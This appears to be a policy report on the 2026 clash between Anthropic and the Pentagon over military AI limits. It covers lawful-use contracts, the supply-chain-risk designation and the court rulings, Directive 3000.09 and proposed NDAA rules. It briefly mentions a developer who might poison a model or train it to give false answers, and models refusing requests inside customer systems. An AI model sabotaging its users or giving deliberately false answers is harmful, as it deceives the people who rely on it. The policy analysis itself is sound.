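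The case against letting a supplier veto military operations is stronger than the case against conditions that both sides know before they sign. A government that dislikes a supplier's conditions can buy elsewhere, as the Pentagon did. Anthropic replied that military decisions belong to the department and that the company had never objected to a particular operation, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*.

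The main objection is that, under an "any lawful use" contract, the officers who want a use and the lawyers who advise them are the first to judge whether it is lawful. A judge would normally consider the question only afterwards, and only if somebody affected found out and could sue, which is unlikely on a classified network.

The standard also permits anything the law does not yet prohibit, including the purchases of Americans' data that worry Warren. Legal experts told Nolan that feeding such data to AI systems can amount in practice to mass surveillance. Michael says the Pentagon has no interest in mass surveillance because "we're not the FBI". That may be true of the present leadership, but later leaders might be interested, and the contract would allow them to use AI on purchased data.

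Some of the limits are policies that the Pentagon can rewrite. OpenAI's published contract forbids the use of its system to direct autonomous weapons wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". OpenAI says the contract refers to these rules as they stood when it was signed, so later changes will not loosen its limits. The published text partly supports this, because it cites the version of Directive 3000.09 dated 25 January 2023, but that date appears in a sentence about testing. The sentence about human control has no date, so a government lawyer could read it as referring to whatever policy is in force at the time.

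### The operational argument

Michael traces his alarm to the American raid in January 2026 that captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Afterwards Anthropic asked Palantir whether the operation had used Claude. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic has called the inquiry routine, but that Palantir and the Pentagon took it as a threat to their access. Michael asked himself what would happen in the next fight if the software went down or "some refusal happened" and left troops at risk. He took the question to Hegseth, and the department's leaders realised that they depended on one supplier, with no alternative.

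Michael has since described two scenarios. In the first, hundreds of drones attack a base at night while soldiers are asleep, and only an automated laser can shoot them down in time. In the second, the United States has 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile, and a human operator cannot tell the warhead from a decoy. Michael says Anthropic offered an exception for each case, but that he concluded exceptions could not work because nobody can predict every use over the next 20 years. Anthropic disputes parts of this account. It called his claim that it told him to phone whenever he needed an exception "patently false", according to a Semafor report that Pirate Wires relayed.

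These are good cases for letting a machine fire in self-defence when people are too slow. They are a weaker argument for using Claude or Gemini this way, because a missile shield needs fast, specialised software and a large language model may be the wrong tool for it.

Michael also groups together different kinds of failure. He has spoken of a rogue developer who might "poison the model" or train it to give false answers on purpose. By August the government had backed away from the claim that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation. A refusal is more plausible, because a model trained to refuse certain requests will still do so in the customer's system without anyone intervening. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention encountered such refusals with the commercial version of Claude.

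An "any lawful use" clause cannot by itself fix such a refusal, because somebody still has to retrain the model or change its filters. Google's reported duty to adjust its safety settings at the government's request may therefore matter more to a commander than the lawful-use standard.

### The June 2026 presidential memorandum

President Trump turned the operational argument into policy on 5 June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders national security agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system their personnel depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly violate the policy. An agency head can grant a waiver for up to a year if national security requires it.

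Trump also wanted more suppliers. He blamed earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and gave agencies 120 days to change their purchasing so they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several companies. Hegseth had 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09.

The order gives more attention to testing than Hegseth's memorandum did. Trump called for "rigorous" testing and told the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to submit standard methods for it within 120 days. He also wrote that commanders remain accountable and that agencies may not use AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the order "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties.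 The ban on unlawful surveillance adds little, since it was already illegal. The order also contains the usual clause that it creates no rights anyone can enforce in court, so outsiders cannot sue the government for breaking its promises on testing or privacy.

The Pentagon had begun to widen its choice of suppliers before the order. On 1 May, it announced agreements with eight companies for its classified networks. Michael said at the time that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", as Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reported. Some of the companies had not yet settled the details of their contracts.

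Having several suppliers reduces the danger that one of them will leave the military without a model. Hegseth's memorandum also reduces this danger by requiring software designs that let the department replace one component without the original contractor's help. Michael also mentioned open-source models, which a customer can run on its own machines and the developer cannot switch off.

The Pentagon still depends on its vendors, because it wants every new model within 30 days and only the developer of a closed model can produce the next version. Replacing a vendor is also slow, and the military kept using Claude in the Iran war after Trump had ordered its removal. Breaking Defense added that the NSA was reportedly using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, despite the ban.

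A supplier that accepts the lawful-use standard can still keep considerable power. OpenAI, which accepted it, runs the safety software in the cloud, updates the filters, and says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms. A filter update that blocked military prompts would be hard to reconcile with Trump's order unless officials had approved it. The Pentagon can reduce this risk by holding its own copy of a model, as it does with Claude, or by reviewing updates before they take effect. It can do either whether or not the supplier has a usage policy.

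### The strategic argument

Hegseth said at SpaceX that the United States had been running "a peacetime science fair" while its potential adversaries ran "a wartime arms race". GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* quoted Michael making a similar point: "Speed defines victory in the AI era". On this view, a country that delays adopting AI to be careful protects nobody if it then loses to a less careful country that adopted it sooner.

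In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Goussac and Boulanin (2026) trace much of this urgency to the rivalry between the United States and China. In 2017 China announced that it would speed up the "intelligentisation" of its armed forces. Its strategy targets weak points in American systems, such as satellite links and supply lines. American officials had been calling AI a competitive necessity since 2015, and several allies followed with their own strategies.

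The same rivalry shaped policy under President Biden. In August 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. Ordinary purchasing is much slower. The Air Force's F-35 fighter began as a concept in the mid-1990s, and the first aircraft arrived in 2011. Palantir and the weapons maker Anduril told a British parliamentary committee that AI companies measure product timelines in weeks or months.

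Ukraine is the most persuasive example for those who want to move faster. It was short of tanks and artillery and turned to cheap drones. Russian jamming then cut the radio links between drones and their pilots, so Ukraine adopted drones that can carry out part of an attack on their own. Through Brave1, a state programme that began in 2023, military units can now buy directly from an online marketplace of more than 1,000 products. Goussac and Boulanin conclude from Ukraine's experience that any advantage from AI can disappear within months, once the enemy finds a countermeasure.

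Companies have added to the pressure. OpenAI has stressed the need to stay ahead of China, and newer defence firms have lobbied for faster purchasing on national security grounds. They may be right, but they profit if governments believe them, so their warnings are weaker evidence than the war in Ukraine.

An untested tool may give no advantage, even to the rival that fields it first. If China rushed an unreliable system into service, the United States would gain little by copying it. Goussac and Boulanin themselves caution that the lack of precise information makes it hard to judge how much AI has affected recent wars. They also note that tests give only a partial picture of how a machine-learning system will fail. Armed forces therefore have to decide whether to wait for firmer proof or accept a different standard, and waiting carries its own risks.

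Ukraine's experience supports moving quickly, but under conditions that the Pentagon's language models often do not meet. Ukrainian units use cheap, expendable drones and soon learn whether one hit its target, whereas an analyst who receives a fluent but wrong intelligence summary may never discover the error. Ukraine also retains some checks. Products on Brave1 reportedly have to pass a legal and ethical review, although little is known about how it works, and the government has said it does not intend to regulate AI in defence.

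Hegseth's memorandum orders officials to measure both how much staff use AI systems and how the systems affect missions, and to base future funding mainly on those measures. Warren complained in July that the department had offered only figures on use.

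## The view that developers should set limits of their own

Some developers accept military customers but want to rule out particular uses themselves. Anthropic has taken this position furthest, refusing to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. When it would not drop these limits, the government tried to cut the company off from all federal work. Courts in California and Washington have since disagreed about what the government could lawfully do.

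### Anthropic's case for two red lines

Anthropic was willing to do military work within limits. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that his company had been the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks, and had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by refusing to serve firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. The Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's limits for two years. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon granted the company a top secret facility clearance, after 18 months of vetting, while both prohibitions were in place.

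Anthropic's objection to fully autonomous weapons is mainly about reliability. Amodei called the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine "vital to the defense of democracy", and accepted that weapons which select and attack targets without human involvement might one day be critical too. But he said today's frontier models were "simply not reliable enough" to power such weapons, and the necessary guardrails did not exist. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make the weapons more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

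Amodei gave no error rates and did not say how reliable a model would have to be for Anthropic to change its mind. Anthropic had never tested Claude for lethal autonomous warfare. That is a good reason to keep Claude out of weapons for now, but it does not show how often Claude would fail.

On surveillance, Amodei pointed out that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, and human analysts would need a very long time to connect them all, but a capable model can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life "automatically and at massive scale". He wrote that, to the extent this is legal, it is only because the law has not caught up with AI. He supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence.

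Better models would weaken the argument about weapons, because a weapon that makes fewer mistakes is less dangerous to civilians. They would strengthen the argument about surveillance, because the government would have a more accurate file on everybody.

Anthropic also argues that it knows best where its models fail. Amodei wrote in an email to Emil Michael on 15 January that the proposed limits came from understanding the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and were not an attempt to second-guess military operations.

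Anthropic trains Claude and studies its errors, so the Pentagon would be unwise to ignore its warnings. But the company cannot see military prompts and takes no part in the Pentagon's evaluations, so it may know less than the Pentagon about how Claude performs in military work. Technical expertise is also little help in deciding how much a government should know about its citizens. Anthropic's main objection to surveillance is political, though it also raised one technical worry, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended.

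Many outsiders took Anthropic's side in court. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists supporting briefs from OpenAI and Google employees, former service secretaries, 149 former judges, the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute and a group of Catholic theologians. It lists one brief for the government, by Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute. These briefs show opposition to the government's punishment of Anthropic more clearly than support for the red lines. More than 100 Google workers did ask for similar limits on Gemini in a February letter to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, Fortune (2026) reported.

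### The negotiations and the deadline

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told the company to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses", the standard that Hegseth extended to every AI contract in January. Anthropic agreed to give up all but two. From 4 December to 4 March, Amodei and Michael exchanged draft wording on those two by email, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if they could not agree.

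Both sides also argued in public. In January Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against AI abuses by democracies, and news reports began to describe the talks. Michael and Amodei each complained in their emails about the "noise".

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute in court, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He also said other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national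 defence requires.

Amodei called these threats contradictory, because one implied that Anthropic was a danger and the other that Claude was essential. They do not fully contradict each other, since a government can need a product and still distrust its maker. But banning a product it needs is an odd response to that distrust.

The Pentagon sent new contract wording before the deadline. Anthropic replied that the wording "made virtually no progress" on preventing the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, according to Fortune (2026). Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, said the department had no interest in either, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. If he was right, the two prohibitions would have restricted the Pentagon little, and the quarrel was mostly about who had the authority to set them. On 26 February Amodei refused the terms, writing that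 Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede".

### The order to all agencies and the designation

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline had passed, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, though the Pentagon and some others would have six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". As worded, this covered even work unrelated to defence. The legal publication Lawfare noted that the administration had apparently dropped its threat to use the Defense Production Act. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

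Agencies began to comply the same day. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude, and the Treasury and the State Department soon cut ties with Anthropic. More than 100 business customers told the company they had doubts about working with it. Anthropic estimated that the full restrictions would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-connected clients, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

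Michael wrote the formal justification, a four-page risk assessment, on Monday 2 March, one business day after the announcement, and Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. Michael argued that the risk had grown when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, and again when it began behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He also cited the company's questions about the use of Claude in a military operation, although Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

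Anthropic received notice of the designation on 4 March. That morning Michael had emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

### Two lawsuits under two laws

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to go to two courts. Section 3252, a defence purchasing law, allows the Pentagon to exclude risky suppliers from its national security systems. Anthropic challenged its designation under that law in the District Court in San Francisco. The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, gives suppliers 60 days to take their case to the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit), as Hickey explained on Lawfare. Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March. In the California case, it also challenged Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on business with military contractors.

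The first ruling came in the California case, where Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March. Courts grant this kind of temporary order when a plaintiff is likely to win and would otherwise suffer lasting harm. Anthropic had argued that the government was retaliating against it for protected speech, had given it no chance to respond, and had misused Section 3252. The injunction suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and the Section 3252 designation, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means. The government appealed in April without asking for an emergency stay, and both sides later agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

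On 8 April, three D.C. Circuit judges refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 act. They accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026), but thought the government's interests outweighed it. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that they compared "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during a war.

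The judges had not yet decided whether the designation was legal, and they agreed to hear the case quickly. MeriTalk reported that in the meantime Anthropic remained shut out of Pentagon contracts but could work with other agencies.

### Lin's decision in August

Lin issued her final decision in the California case on 27 August. She ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, which the First Amendment protects. She also found that the government had denied the company the notice and chance to respond that the Fifth Amendment requires. If officials had asked, Anthropic could have corrected their mistaken belief that it could access Claude after delivery.

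In Lin's view, the designation also violated Section 3252, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system. She read the law as a defence against covert acts, but Anthropic had stated its terms openly. Nothing in the record showed that Hegseth had considered less intrusive measures, as the law requires. The Pentagon's regulations also assign the risk assessment to its under secretary for intelligence, but Michael had written it while negotiating the contract.

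The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to ban contractors from all business with Anthropic. Lin rejected only one of the company's main claims, that Trump's order exceeded his constitutional powers. She dismissed some other claims against particular agencies.

Government lawyers argued that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms without saying so publicly. Two days before Amodei's public statement, Hegseth had threatened the designation as a penalty for refusal, which gives their argument some support. Lin replied that nobody in the government had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute reached the press. She also took Michael's email of 4 March, and the White House's April talks with Anthropic about working together on its new model, Mythos, as evidence that the government did not really fear sabotage.

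The government's better argument, which its lawyers made at a hearing in July, was that Anthropic's models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon could not evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware (Huamani, 2026, *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for ‘arrogance,’ and that’s illegal*). Lin answered that other developers' models are just as opaque. The government had also offered no evidence that its own tests would miss tampering by Anthropic.

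### The appeals court's decision in September

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the designation under the 2018 act. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) is the best public summary of the court's reasoning. It quotes the opinions at length, but its criticism of the ruling is partisan because CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in court.

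The act covers suppliers that may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a system, including to "deny" its operation. Anthropic argued that Congress had hostile states and other bad actors in mind. The majority replied that "manipulate" can simply mean to control something skilfully, and "deny" can mean to decline to grant something. On that reading, a supplier can be a risk without a bad motive, because what matters is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

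Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the act was meant for "nefarious actors" who use deception. She objected that, under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a threat as soon as it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. Anthropic's only technical way to enforce such restrictions would be to train a later version of Claude to refuse certain requests.

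The rulings differ partly because of the wording of the laws. Someone can "manipulate" a system without the hostility that "subvert" implies. The D.C. Circuit's case was also narrower, as it did not include Trump's order to all agencies or Hegseth's ban on contractors. The government had stressed on 3 September that the two designations were "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

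The judges also disagreed about how far to trust the government. Lin accepted that she owed it deference on national security, but she still looked for a reason to believe that Anthropic would sabotage its model and found none. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the D.C. Circuit majority, said that such assessments call for "more deference" and concluded that Hegseth had not exceeded his authority under the act or the Constitution. Different statutory wording cannot explain why only one court found a constitutional violation, because both designations arose from the same dispute.

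### The restrictions that still apply

In mid-November 2026, the four measures against Anthropic stood as follows:

| Measure | Whom it affects | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order to stop using Anthropic's technology | All federal agencies | Lin ruled that carrying it out was unlawful |
| Hegseth's ban on commercial activity with Anthropic | Every company that does business with the military | Lin ruled it unlawful, and the government concedes that it had no legal basis |
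| Designation under Section 3252 | Suppliers of the Pentagon's national security systems | Lin ruled it unlawful |
| Designation under the 2018 act | The Pentagon's suppliers and their subcontractors | In force |

Anthropic therefore remains outside the Pentagon's supply chain, but it can sell to other agencies, and to defence contractors for unrelated work. Some contractors may avoid it altogether. After the September decision, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

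On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, as Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reported. The case was still open in mid-November. In *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, Axios said in August that it expected the government to appeal the California ruling.

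The September decision makes it riskier for any developer to set limits. The Pentagon could always decline to buy a model whose terms it disliked. It can now also treat those terms as a security risk and keep the developer out of other companies' defence contracts. Anthropic has enough other customers to survive that, but a smaller company might not.

### Objections to limits set by companies

Hegseth complained that "unelected tech executives" were trying to decide the fate of the armed forces. The Pentagon's freedom to buy elsewhere answers his complaint well only if other suppliers are available, and in early 2026 Claude was reportedly the only frontier model on its classified systems. When a government depends on one supplier, that supplier's conditions work much like public policy that nobody voted on. The objection has been somewhat weaker since May, when the Pentagon added other suppliers.

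It still applies to the limits Anthropic chose. The company permitted offensive cyber operations, which can also do great harm, but not mass surveillance of Americans. There may be good reasons for treating the two differently, but the public had no say in the choice.

A company can also drop its limits when they become expensive. Google did so with its pledge on weapons and surveillance, and Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during the talks. Anthropic kept the last two even though it expected to lose billions of dollars, which is strong evidence that its leaders meant them, but their commitment does not bind future leaders. The company is preparing to sell shares to the public, and new shareholders may care more about defence revenue. Michael's email of 4 March also suggests that the two sides had almost agreed on wording, although it does not show which side had changed its position.

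The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, joined a brief in support of Anthropic, but it argues that people's protection from surveillance should not depend on a company's choice. Americans whose records the government has bought have no contract with Anthropic and cannot enforce its usage policy. The policy covers only Claude, so the government can turn to another developer's model. Amodei's argument leads to a similar conclusion. If mass surveillance is legal only because the law has fallen behind, a company's refusal can delay it, but the lasting remedy is to change the law.

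## The view that legislatures should set the rules

Some lawyers and policy researchers think Congress, rather than AI developers or the Pentagon, should decide how the armed forces may use AI. Limits set by law, they argue, would bind every supplier and every administration to the same rules. Congress has so far done little more than require the Pentagon to report to it. But in June 2026 a Senate committee approved detailed rules on autonomous weapons and a restriction on domestic surveillance as part of the annual defence bill. Congress was still working on the bill in December.

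### The case for legislation

Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor, objected in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* that a defence secretary and a chief executive were settling the rules between themselves. Writing on Lawfare a week before Anthropic's deadline, he agreed that a company may attach conditions to its product, although it may then lose the customer. He also agreed with the Pentagon that Lockheed Martin should not sell the military an F-35 and then choose its missions.

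He argued that only legislation can set limits that outlast a change of supplier or president. The government can buy a less restricted model elsewhere if Anthropic keeps its restrictions, and new Pentagon leaders can withdraw their predecessors' promises of restraint.

People who side with Anthropic because they distrust the Trump administration might feel differently about another company and another president. Rozenshtein imagines an administration in 2029 that wants to drop xAI because the company refuses to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. He thinks the administration should be free to do so. He also doesn't treat Anthropic's red lines as obviously correct, since AI analysis of public information might uncover real threats and autonomous weapons might sometimes reduce casualties. He wants elected legislators to decide both issues because reasonable people disagree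 about them.

Castro (2026), in *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, gives companies a larger role. Castro is a vice president at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a research institute with some corporate funding. He notes that contractors in aerospace and cybersecurity routinely set testing requirements and operating limits, and he sees built-in safeguards as a useful backup to the military's own checks. But he argues that people will treat a safeguard as negotiable if the government can remove it by threatening a company's contract. He therefore wants Congress to clarify what the law allows, and the Pentagon to publish detailed doctrine on human control and auditing. In October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) also called for "robust guardrails" in the annual defence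 bill.

A later Congress can repeal a law, and a president can interpret it narrowly or ignore it. A law is still harder to undo than a contract or a Pentagon policy, because repeal takes a vote in both chambers.

### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09. It covers weapons that can attack targets on their own after a person activates them. These weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

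The directive does not require a person to approve each attack. *The NDAA*, a commentary for the research group LawAI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), cites Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that the directive calls for human involvement in broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. An officer could study an area, decide that the weapon is suitable for it, and then let the weapon operate by itself.

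In Sayler's example, a person has made a judgment, but not about any particular target. This is how the Pentagon can say that it requires human judgment while Anthropic worries about weapons that choose their own targets. The directive does not clearly define how much judgment is "appropriate", which depends on the weapon and the circumstances.

It does set out a review by senior officials. Before formal development begins, an autonomous weapon normally needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael. Before the military uses the weapon in operations, the first two must approve it again, together with the under secretary for acquisition. Any of these officials can ask for a waiver if there is an "urgent military need", and the deputy secretary of defence decides whether to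 grant it.

The waiver is sensible for a war in which the enemy changes tactics every few months, but every official involved in it works for the Pentagon. Outsiders could not know how often the department used the waiver unless Congress required it to report that.

### What the Pentagon must tell Congress

Congress has done so in stages, through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets defence policy and authorises military spending. Basumallik and colleagues describe three successive duties to inform the congressional defence committees:

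| Defence act | What the Pentagon must report | When |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 | Any change to Directive 3000.09, and the reasons for it | In a briefing within 30 days |
| Fiscal 2025 | Lethal autonomous weapons that it has approved or deployed, including any under a waiver | Every year through 2029 |
| Fiscal 2026, section 1061 | Each waiver, with the reason, the weapon it covers and how long it should last | In writing within 30 days |

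The fiscal 2026 act became law on 18 December 2025, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. A notice under section 1061 must be unclassified, though the Pentagon can add a classified annex. The committees can therefore discuss the basic facts openly, but the law does not give them a veto, and soldiers may have used the weapon before the notice arrives. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Pentagon need not send a new notice if a waiver lasts longer than expected.

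Section 1535 of the same act required the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026 to prepare for advanced AI and artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most intellectual work). The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs lead the committee. They must report to Congress by 31 January 2027 with a policy for evaluating and governing such systems, an assessment of what adversaries are doing, and a strategy with guardrails for human decision-making.

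This committee could make senior officials think about problems they might otherwise postpone. But it has no staff or budget and needs to meet only once every three months, so it may meet just three or four times before the report is due. At the end of June, no public document showed whether the committee existed. The law does not require the Pentagon to announce it, so the lack of a public record is weak evidence of neglect. Senator Jim Banks had asked Hegseth in March for a briefing on the plans.

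### The Senate committee's rules

The fiscal 2027 bill could go beyond reporting. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version in June, including a section on autonomous weapons that largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The committee's Republican majority accepted that section, according to Liang (2026) in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

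The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but says more about what it means in practice. Autonomous weapons would have to:

- let human operators supervise them, and intervene or shut them down
- have a fail-safe that allows manual control
- give the people in charge enough data to monitor them
- keep records of the data and logic behind their choice of targets
- comply with international law, the rules of engagement and Pentagon policy.

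The draft would also make the directive's review process a legal requirement. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to check that the weapons work in realistic conditions, against an enemy that adapts. The office might struggle, since the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds. Another provision would create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

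The committee included one absolute prohibition, on using AI or autonomous technology to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting as well.

The draft is less strict on weapons than the headline of Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) suggests. The draft would prohibit lethal force only when it is used "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". A weapon that selects its own targets could meet that standard if commanders had judged carefully where to use it and could still stop it. Liang concludes that the Senate Armed Services Committee largely endorsed the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons. According to its own summary, the committee would also permit a new combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems.

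Bloomberg Law reported that the draft would ban using the technology to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. That sounds broader than Anthropic's red line on mass surveillance. Liang found the draft's protections less specific than those in other Democratic senators' proposals. The ban's scope would depend largely on its exceptions and on whether monitoring includes analysing purchased records, the practice that worries Amodei and Warren.

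### Senator Kelly's amendment

Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat and former Navy combat pilot, contributed the requirement that commanders and operators keep "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. He had introduced the idea on 4 June in a separate bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, and the committee adopted substantial parts of that bill.

O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*, say that the amendment would effectively override President Trump's 5 June order to rewrite Directive 3000.09, because it would prevent the Pentagon from removing people from the kill chain. This probably overstates the conflict. Trump did not order the Pentagon to remove people, and the directive already leaves it a lot of freedom. The amendment would set a minimum standard for any new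 directive. The Senate draft does not mention the existing waiver, so Basumallik and colleagues think it is unclear whether the Pentagon could still use it.

Kelly himself voted against the full bill, which the committee approved by 18 votes to 9. He objected to its $1.15 trillion cost and to a lack of transparency, and accused Trump of defying Congress by going to war with Iran. The vote is therefore a poor measure of support for the AI rules.

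Other legislators have tried to make the standard more precise. Coons's bill in the U.S. Senate (2026) would have the defence secretary sort weapons into two levels, based on whether a failure would pose a moderate to high risk to human life, or little to none. Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* would set design and safety requirements for both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. In the House, Don Beyer's *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* would require appropriate levels of "human command responsibility". That wording makes it easier to say who must answer for an attack, but does not necessarily prevent bad attacks.

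O'Shaughnessy and Oyer cite the technology scholar Kevin Baker, who argues that the Maven Smart System relied on old information in the American strike on an Iranian school. The school had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound until 2016 at the latest, and nobody had updated the database. If Baker is right, requiring a person to approve each target might not have saved the school, because that person could have relied on the same database. The Senate's record-keeping rule would at least help investigators trace the error, if it covers software that recommends targets as well as weapons that attack them.

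### The House provisions and the December text

The House draft was clearer on that point. A subcommittee's May text in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would have the Pentagon update its policies on autonomous weapons and on AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. Such systems would include a language model that helps analysts choose targets, even though the model is not a weapon.

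In other respects the House asked for less. Its draft requires the Pentagon to write new rules on approval, testing, human involvement and auditing, but leaves most of their content to the department. The version that Basumallik and colleagues examined gives the Pentagon a year to write the rules, compared with 90 days under Trump's order. That version does require procedures to identify the commanders or operators responsible for authorising, supervising and ending a use of force. The May text also contains a programme for reporting AI incidents and a framework for getting new models onto Pentagon platforms quickly.

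The House passed its bill on 22 July. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a text that it said came from negotiations over the House bill and its own. The same day, the House released a version named the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, which did not yet have a bill number. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) indicates that the chambers had not resolved all their differences. Both chambers still had to pass a final text and send it to the president.

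The opening titles of the House version, which deal with procurement and research, include some narrower provisions on AI and autonomy, such as standards for autonomous defences against small drones, autonomy requirements for uncrewed naval vessels, and a trial of tools to protect the data in AI systems. None of them generally limits autonomous weapons or surveillance. The House had placed its update of Directive 3000.09 in a later title, on cyberspace, so the opening titles do not show whether that update or the Senate committee's stricter rules survived the negotiations. The June provisions remain proposals that no supplier or commander has to follow.

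### International talks

An American law would bind only American forces, which matters to officials who fear that China will move faster. International rules could ease that fear, but they are at an earlier stage. After 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing rules for autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

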